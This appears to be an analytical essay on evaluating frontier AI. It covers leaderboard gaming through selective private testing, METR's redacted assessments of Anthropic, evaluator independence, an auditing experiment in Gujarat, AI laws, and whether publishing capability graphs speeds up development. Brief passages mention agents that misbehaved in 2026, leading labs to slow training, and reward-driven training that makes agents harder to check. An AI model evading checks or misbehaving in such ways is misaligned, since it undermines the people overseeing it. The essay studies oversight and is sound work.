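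In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had both an interest in the result and inside experience of how the site worked.

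Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. If a score is typically off by 10 points, the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

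LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a company that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences within that margin.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning a contest from 50% to less than 52%, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

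New votes correct for luck, but not for a company choosing the version that Arena's users like best. LMArena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the votes reflect what people need from a model, which we can't learn from the votes alone.

Companies also receive users' requests and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

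To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had learned to suit the test. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The experiment is good evidence that tuning is possible, but weak evidence of how much it changed the actual rankings.

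LMArena said any provider could test private versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab doing so, and suspected that only some providers knew they could. LMArena promised to make the rule explicit and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. It did not promise to follow the paper's first recommendation, which was to publish every private score. The programmer Simon Willison had already complained that LMArena's initial response skipped this point.

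Unequal access can make a common measure worse than none. Suppose one company's model has a true score of 1200, a competitor's has 1210, and measured scores are typically off by 10 points. If each company submits one version, the better model ranks higher about 76% of the time. If the company with the weaker model can submit 27 identical copies and keep the best score, the better model ranks higher only about 19% of the time, so a customer would do better choosing at random than following the ranking.

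A popular measure can also be a bad one. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of developers' mentions of the benchmark in 2025 came after that report. Developers had little reason to drop a test that their competitors were still using.

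A flawed measure does much less harm if readers know how it is flawed. In the example of the two companies, a customer who knew that one had made 27 attempts could subtract about 20 points from its score, and would then usually pick the better model.

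## How much is an outside verdict worth when the developer controls access and publication?

Evaluators can warn readers about a flaw only if they are free to publish it. They can publish nearly anything they find by testing a public model. But they need the developer's permission to study unreleased models, internal data or a company's decisions, and developers usually want some control over the report in return, so evaluators with more access are often less free to publish what they find.

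### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

This reason deserves some weight, because a competitor that learned how Anthropic had sped up might do the same, and dangerous models would arrive sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how many redactions the company would have made for commercial reasons alone.

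METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published its main conclusions freely and described every redaction that was important to those conclusions. These descriptions were limited because METR found some redactions hard to explain without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. METR worked under the same terms when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

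Readers can check the growth in Anthropic's index on the graph METR published, but not METR's judgment that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, because most of the reasons for it are missing. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. So even readers who are certain that METR would never lie have to trust that it weighed ambiguous evidence sensibly.

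METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa), and it reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. In a post that AP (2026) reported, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

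Developers can also leave evidence out of a document from the start instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Anthropic did give METR an unredacted version of its report on sabotage by the same model, and METR reviewed both the redactions and the argument. A reader who compared the two reports by counting redactions would probably think the first was more open.

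### How the terms have changed

METR's agreements with developers have become less restrictive over time. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the report had left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

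Anthropic could also have vetoed some of METR's earlier reviews. As recently as September 2026, it could edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before the summary appeared in Anthropic's own system card. METR wrote the first draft and signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions when it began offering the evaluators employee-like access in October. According to EconoTimes, it kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show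 the evidence to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

| METR's work | What METR could use | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's assurances | Approval of the whole report |
| Exercise with four developers, 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and confidential evidence | Which non-public evidence appeared |
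| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the text, but METR signed off on it |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Unreleased models' scores, training data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

None of these developers paid METR, but they gave it free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis in the November assessment. Staff time limits METR more than money does. Its small team had eleven weeks to understand research that hundreds of Anthropic employees were doing, and it could ask only for evidence it knew or guessed existed.

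An evaluator's right to disclose that a developer vetoed publication can be worth as much as the review itself. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, so the government in the earlier example allows models by default, with an average loss of 10. Out of 1,000 models, an evaluator reviews 500 with the same test as before and flags 90, half of which are dangerous. If it publishes every review, the government restricts those 90 models and the average loss falls to 7.3.

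If the developer quietly blocks every bad review, the government can't distinguish the 90 flagged models from the 500 that nobody reviewed. Of these 590 models, 95 are dangerous, or about 16%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the government allows them all, and the average loss returns to 10, its level without any reviews. If the evaluator may announce that the developer blocked a review, the government can identify the 90 models again, and the loss falls back to 7.3.

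This works only because the developer in the example never blocks a good review. If a company heavily redacts every report, whatever the findings, readers can hardly treat a redaction as a warning. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting applies equally to reassuring and alarming evidence, so readers can't infer much from its heavy redactions. METR's freedom to publish its own conclusions matters more to them than its right to mention the redactions.

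### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

An auditor can use a developer's private information to answer a question, then give others the answer without the information. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering". He doesn't mean the term as a criticism, and expects to replace it because it sounds like one.

By his definition, a report launders evidence if its conclusion relies on facts it leaves out. If an evaluator writes that a model scored 65% on a secret test, readers have to take the number on trust, but they know what the evaluator found. If the evaluator writes only that private evidence makes the risk look acceptable, they also have to trust its reasoning. METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is mostly the second kind of claim, while its graph of index scores is closer to the first.

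Evaluators also keep secrets. A government institute that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon may keep its questions private so that developers can't train on them and terrorists can't learn from them. Shlegeris treats this separately from protecting a company's secrets. The distinction is useful because the developer doesn't control the evaluator's secrecy, so it can't use it to hide bad news.

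The advantage of laundering is that a company may show an evaluator things it would never publish. But Shlegeris expects companies to share less if evaluators use this private information to rank them against each other. Evaluators also have to decide what to conclude when a company refuses to share. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of developers' safety practices, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then thought the scorecard less credible. But if evaluators make their best guess about whatever a company hides, a company with unusually bad practices does better by hiding them.

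Two of Cotra's arguments for evidence transparency count against publishing only a verdict. Publishing the evidence would let outside scientists help set safety standards, and it would let readers judge the evaluators. Outside scientists need the evidence because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. With only a verdict, they can't propose other explanations for what the evaluator saw.

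A verdict without an explanation also makes it easier for a company to choose an evaluator it expects to be friendly. An evaluator that has to explain its evidence and methods risks embarrassment if it overlooks something obvious.

How much these arguments count against laundering depends on how much judgment a conclusion requires. Suppose an evaluator reads a company's logs to find out whether its bioweapon filters ran in March. Any competent person with complete logs would give the same answer, so little is lost if the logs stay private. But informed people who saw the same evidence disagreed about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. An outside scientist would mostly want to check the reasoning behind a conclusion like that, and Anthropic redacted much of it.

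A company that can't publish the evidence behind an outside evaluation could let a second, unrelated team study it and report whether it agrees with the first. A disagreement would show readers how much the conclusion depended on judgment while revealing almost nothing to competitors. Confidentiality rules currently make even informal checks difficult. Under the policy that METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly involved may discuss the most sensitive information, so most of METR's own staff can't criticise the work.

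### How independent is METR?

A second team of evaluators would help less if it shared friends and former employers with the first. SE Gyges (2026) questions METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing its social ties to Anthropic, its staffing, and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access.

Some ties between evaluators and developers are public. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic. METR's technical staff includes Joe Benton, who used to do research at Anthropic.

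Evaluators with ties like these may accept the same assumptions as a company's staff without noticing, because they have the same background. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no shares in the company doesn't address this. The ties don't show that anyone at METR has softened a finding. They are hard to avoid, because few people understand frontier training well enough to assess it, and many of them learned it at the companies they would be assessing.

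METR's finances give less reason for suspicion. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. A developer that disliked a report couldn't cut METR's budget, but it could stop providing free tokens, which METR describes as significant, and refuse to cooperate on the next report.

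This last possibility is the most serious of Gyges's concerns. Under Shlegeris's post, one reader compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. METR earns nothing from Anthropic, but it could not have written the November assessment without Anthropic's data. METR's purpose is to publish evidence about frontier AI, so losing access to that data might hurt it as much as losing a large client would hurt an accounting firm.

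Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning". He added that his organisation, Redwood, was mostly free of it because Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could manage without them. An evaluator in that position can publish a finding even if doing so ends its relationship with the developer. However, it would also be less likely to have the inside access needed for such a finding, unless the developer had already granted it for another reason.

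METR's record is the best reply to Gyges. METR publicly wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR reported that the company might have crossed a warning threshold it had said it was below. Anthropic responded to the first criticism by giving METR more access, so criticism has evidently not ended the relationship.

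However, METR agreed with Anthropic in both cases that the risk of a catastrophe was low. A report that Anthropic's models were too dangerous to keep using would harm the company far more than criticism of a survey, and METR has never had to publish such a report. Its record therefore shows that it will criticise Anthropic's evidence, but shows less about how the two organisations would behave in a real emergency.

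Developers can reduce this dependence by working with more evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations. OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. If one lost its access after an unwelcome report, the other three could still ask why. An evaluator that works with several developers also depends less on any one of them.

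### When employees talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on individual employees as well as on companies. Documents rarely show which experiments people skipped, which warnings managers ignored or which numbers nobody believed, so evaluators have to ask employees. An employee who answers takes a personal risk, even if the company has approved the interview.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

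The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator and still have a legitimate complaint about how the employee passed on a particular document.

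The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. If it is unclear which helpful disclosures could get them fired, careful employees will say less than they are allowed to. They will answer the evaluator's question but not mention a related problem it didn't know to ask about. The evaluator would still get its interviews, and its report would look just as thorough.

An access agreement could reduce this risk by stating in advance what staff may discuss and by letting evaluators speak to them without a manager present. It could also require the developer to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone over contact with them. Without such terms, employees may decide it is safest to say very little, even when the developer has formally granted generous access.

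### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Other industries have long had auditors who depend on the companies they check. The best evidence on the effects of changing that arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. An auditor that reported a violation might lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

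Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. In about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed several conditions at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
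- They sent a separate technical team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at these plants to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are tiny airborne particles such as soot, but the true figure was 59%. Implausibly many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, much as an unusual number of Los Angeles restaurants scored exactly 90.

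Under the new conditions, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Average emissions at these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. A standard deviation measures how much plants normally differ from each other, so this is a modest but real change. Accurate reports seem to have made managers expect penalties, because the regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

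A related experiment in Gujarat suggests that more checking is not enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) increased government inspections at a random group of plants. These plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for a violation. But their average pollution didn't fall significantly, and the regulator did not impose costly penalties more often. The extra inspections did not find more of the extreme polluters, which the regulator most wanted to punish.

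The first lesson for AI is that it matters who chooses the evaluator, as well as who pays. METR takes no fee from developers, so it avoids the most obvious incentive problem in Gujarat, where plants paid their auditors. But developers still decide whether to let METR in, what to show it and whether to invite it back. This control gives them some of the influence that the plants had through fees. Paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't change this, but having a regulator decide which evaluators get access, and for how long, would.

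Random assignment is harder to copy because AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and its evaluators have very different skills. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms that could measure smoke from a chimney. METR has said that it lacks expertise in biological weapons, so assigning it a developer's bioweapons tests by lottery would make little sense. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject and rotate them, so that a developer couldn't count on having the same one next year.

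Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to adopt, at least for test results. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model with the same harness. In EconoTimes' report on METR's access to Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But a judgment like "the risk is very low" cannot be checked this way. Someone could repeat the reasoning, but if the two judgments differed, nobody could say which was wrong.

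The experiment also depended on a clear legal limit and a regulator that could enforce it. AI evaluators mostly measure models against thresholds the developers wrote, and in most places a developer that crosses one faces no penalty beyond any in its own policy. Based on the evidence from Gujarat, better incentives for evaluators should still make their reports more accurate, but it is much less certain that developers would then behave differently.

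### What the law requires

Developers have mostly granted deep access voluntarily. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can usually reinterpret or eventually abandon such a pledge without breaking a law, but several legislatures have started to make parts of the arrangement compulsory.

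California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what sort of material it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This redaction rule doesn't cover an evaluator's report, but it preserves an original that state officials could later compare with the public version, whereas METR's readers have no such original.

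SB 53 also protects some safety employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That provision does not mention private evaluators, so an employee who told METR the same thing might have less protection. Much of the uncertainty about interviews therefore remains.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, it mainly requires developers to disclose more about themselves. It gives evaluators more claims to check, but no right to enter a company to verify them.

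Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A developer covered by the law can't stop having audits after a bad year. But an auditor that the developer can replace still has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did, and requiring audits could attract firms that compete on leniency. The quality of these audits will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether anybody repeats their work.

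The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. If a developer's documents don't settle whether it is following the rules, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

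An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't need to stay on good terms with the developer, which removes the weakness that both Gyges and Shlegeris's reader worry about most. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may learn little more from such an evaluation than it did from METR's. The officials making the decision would see the evidence, while outside scientists would still have to take the result largely on trust.

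The United States has no comparable federal law, though three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ in how the regulator would obtain evidence. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

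The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have much the same access as METR's six staff at Anthropic, except that the company could not ask them to leave. The act would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, giving them a financial reason to take the evaluators' findings seriously. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, evaluators would depend on developers' permission until well into 2028.

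## Does public measurement speed up AI development if developers already have their own tests?

Anthropic said it redacted details from METR's November report because they could help competitors speed up. Some people who worry about AI make the same objection to the published conclusions. A graph that shows AI models improving quickly may attract money and talent that make them improve even faster, leaving less time to prepare for the dangers.

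The usual reply to the claim that public measurement speeds up AI development is that developers already know how good their models are. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) reports that OpenAI used an October 2025 livestream to announce goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described progress by how long a task would take people and put current models at about five hours, citing their results against the best human contestants in competitions. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so OpenAI was evidently using its own figures.

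OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by the following September, the company's own measurements showed it had reached the first goal. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), covers how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, how that compares with the cost of staff, where the researchers' time goes and how many experiments they run. It also includes an "OpenAI ECI", apparently the company's own version of Epoch AI's public index, like Anthropic's. So developers do borrow methods from outsiders, even if they learn little from the published scores.

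METR's scores also arrive late. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. It measures some models much later or never. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 all lacked estimates, although their developers must have had a good idea of what the models could do.

This reply is persuasive about developers, but publication also informs outsiders, including investors, customers and job-seekers. An investor who learns that AI is improving quickly may pay for more computers, and an engineer may decide to join an AI company. If a score becomes prestigious, developers may work harder on the abilities it measures. And if everyone comes to expect a certain pace, a company that falls behind may feel pressure to catch up.

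Showing that publication mainly informs outsiders doesn't settle the question, because both the benefits and most of the harms depend on what outsiders do with the information. A participant in a forum discussion about capability benchmarks pointed out that people who think AI is a fad are reluctant both to regulate it and to fund it, so a test designed to convince them is as useful to a company that wants their money as it is to people who want regulation.

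### Christiano's case for publishing

In 2023, Paul Christiano made the fullest early case for publishing evaluation details. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation. Its evaluation team had just described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but withheld transcripts and the details of its agents. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and react to the results.) The team asked Christiano to explain publicly why he thought it should eventually share much more.

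Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do were 5 to 10 times the harm from accelerating AI development. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and he expected governments to react mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities unless a dramatic accident came first.

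He thought the downsides were smaller for three reasons. Many people were already trying to scale AI up as fast as they could and were running short of computers and trained staff, so one more enthusiast would add little. The people who set the pace worked with the models every day and already had a sense of their strengths, so written results would mostly help others. And recent progress had come largely from scale, which doesn't require detailed knowledge of what models can do.

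He also doubted that tests would inspire many inventions that wouldn't have appeared anyway. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several people had independently discovered that it did better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning first.

Christiano also argued that improving AI agents early would slow later progress by using up the easy gains. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models but, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, a little extra investment would later produce a sudden jump. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through early work on agents would slow it by half a day later.

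He also thought that a later day was worth about twice as much as an early one, because researchers can study dangerous systems better once they exist, and governments pay more attention. Counting the value of an early day as 1, the calculation is:

*net loss = (1 day lost × 1) − (0.5 days returned × 2) = 0*

The result is very sensitive to the half-day estimate, and Christiano was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. If no time is recovered, the net loss is a full day, and if 0.9 days are recovered, the net gain is 0.8 days. This made him ambivalent about speeding up agents, which he thought would be a poor way to improve safety. But it also made him worry much less about publishing information whose main downside was better agents.

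### How the premises have aged

Agents are no longer neglected. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing. The company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

Christiano points out in a footnote that if every part of AI development sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, so the time returned must average zero across all areas. It is positive for neglected areas and negative for heavily funded ones. Agents were neglected but have moved towards being heavily funded, so the half day has probably shrunk or disappeared.

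By Christiano's reasoning, 2026 also falls in the later period, so losing a day now without gaining any time back would do as much harm as losing two days in 2023. By contrast, he had estimated the net harm of speeding up agents in 2023 at about zero.

Another premise was that agents are relatively safe because people can follow the steps they take. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied at the time that developers would increasingly train agents on whole tasks and reward success however the agent achieved it. He said this would make agents harder to check. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that he was broadly right about the training, since it contrasts current growth with growth before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good, so the case for publishing doesn't depend on this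 premise.

The premise about enthusiasts has become stronger. A company that has already promised to spend $800 billion on computing probably can't spend much faster in response to a promising graph, and any extra money competes for the same chips and engineers. Each day of acceleration does more harm now than it did in 2023, but publication is probably less likely to cause one.

Christiano guessed that the benefits would be 5 to 10 times the costs. If the costs were three times as large as he thought, the benefits would still be about 1.7 to 3.3 times the costs. His estimate of the benefits looks more doubtful. METR's acceleration report led to little visible action in its first weeks, far short of cutting the risk by tens of percent. If better understanding did only a tenth as much good as he expected, the ratio would fall to between 0.5 and 1, and publication would do net harm or at best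 break even.

### A survey of people who worry about AI

In 2023, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh this. The results could convince people that powerful AI was near, if that was true, and would make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities.

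Before going ahead, she wanted to rule out the unilateralist's curse. When any of several people can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic is likely to take it, even if most of the others would rightly advise against it. So she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years whether the funding would be good or bad overall.

Of the 30 people who replied, 11 answered "positive", 14 answered "lean positive", one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Nobody chose "negative". Their first instincts were less favorable, as only 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn.

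Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, a slim majority (25 of 47) would have favoured it. The choice of people matters more than the missing replies. Cotra tried to include different schools of thought, but everyone she asked had chosen a career in reducing AI risk, and many such people believe the world underestimates AI. A survey of economists who study technology investment might have been more informative about how much development would speed up.

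The answers also weren't fully independent of Cotra's own view. Her email gave her conclusion before asking the question, much as Anthropic told its staff what it expected before surveying them about Opus 4.6. One of the respondents was Christiano, who was married to her. She disclosed the marriage and excluded his organisation from the funding, but his argument and her survey are less independent of each other than they first appear.

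The question was only whether the effect would be good or bad, so someone who thought the benefits barely exceeded the harms could give the same answer as someone who thought they were ten times as large. Respondents were also told to ignore what else Cotra could do with the time and money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most positive respondents, put the chance that she had something better to do at about 50%. The funding programme also didn't exist yet. Habryka leaned positive but said he would object if the money paid for, say, a $5 million training run on a large variety of games.

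The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the views of her field, but weak evidence about the size of the acceleration, because respondents were not asked to estimate it.

### The dispute over METR's graph

METR's time-horizon graph, published in March 2025, gave the argument a real example. It became much more famous than anything the evaluation team had published in 2023. A forum user found the graph very helpful for thinking about the future, but called it "approximately the last benchmark" they wanted developers to optimise, because models score well on it by completing long tasks relevant to AI research.

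A METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, accepted that drawing attention to such a measure during intense hype inevitably adds to the hype. But he argued that companies already believed AI could soon improve itself and were openly trying to make that happen, while the public didn't believe it. He said the graph gave the public information that companies already had, and that METR used it to advise policymakers and help companies write their safety policies.

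The researcher also said what the world would look like if acceleration were the graph's main effect:

- Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents.
- Business customers would choose between models by their time horizons.
- Companies would have plans, leaked or public, to reach a 16-hour horizon by a certain quarter.

This list is useful because people can check parts of it. OpenAI's goals come closest to the last item. They have dates, and the company now defines its "research intern" partly by tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI may have picked up this way of describing progress from METR. But it measured its success with its own data, and a company that wanted to automate research would probably have set a similar goal without the graph.

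The other two signs are harder to observe because METR's conversations with companies and the reasons behind large business contracts are mostly private. The list would also miss almost any speedup that comes through investment, since investors could put large sums into AI because of the graph without any developer mentioning it in a plan.

METR took some steps to limit competition between developers. It didn't colour-code the models by company or publish a leaderboard, and it discussed risks in several parts of the original paper. It also kept many of its tasks private, though largely to protect the test, and added warnings and follow-up studies. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that many people had overstated the precision of the measurements and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

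The 2023 team had gone further by publishing only the number of agents that completed each task. It pointed out that this made models harder to compare, after a reader of Christiano's essay worried that companies would compete for the best result. The time-horizon graph gives every model its own number, so anyone can turn it into a ranking in a few minutes. The missing colours and leaderboard are therefore a fairly small obstacle.

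The METR researcher mentioned stronger measures, such as publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, and found none of them appealing. That seems right about making a worse benchmark, which would mislead governments as well as investors. Publishing less often is a more serious option, because a yearly figure would still inform legislation, which moves slowly, and would give companies fewer occasions to celebrate a record.

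One of the researcher's supporting arguments was that a small push to AI development was unlikely to cross a dangerous threshold soon, because more capable agents had misbehaved somewhat less than he had expected. The incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some of their training in 2026 have weakened that argument.

An employee of a frontier developer said in the discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks. Companies now have hundreds of millions of users, the employee said, and an ordinary person choosing between two products doesn't know or care about test results. The employee agreed that developers have reasons to want models that can handle long tasks and AI research, but said METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it".

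The employee knows more about this than most people but also has an interest in denying that his company chases scores. His account fits other evidence, though. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the published tasks lasting between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours involve machine-learning engineering or cybersecurity contests, and that OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting these skills. If developers were already working on what the graph measures, the graph did little to change their direction. This doesn't settle whether they could raise their scores by training on similar tasks.

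### Investors and Moore's law

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay from June 2026, makes the best-known case against the graph. The writer had spent a lot of time on capability tests, including making one of METR's tasks, and had become less proud of that work. The writer asks who used the graph and for what.

Its main example is *2026*, which the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published that January. *2026* said that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. It cited METR and extended the trend to predict that agents would reliably complete a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The essay also cites an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who wrote, apparently at least partly as a joke, that the graph had become an institution on which global stock markets depended.

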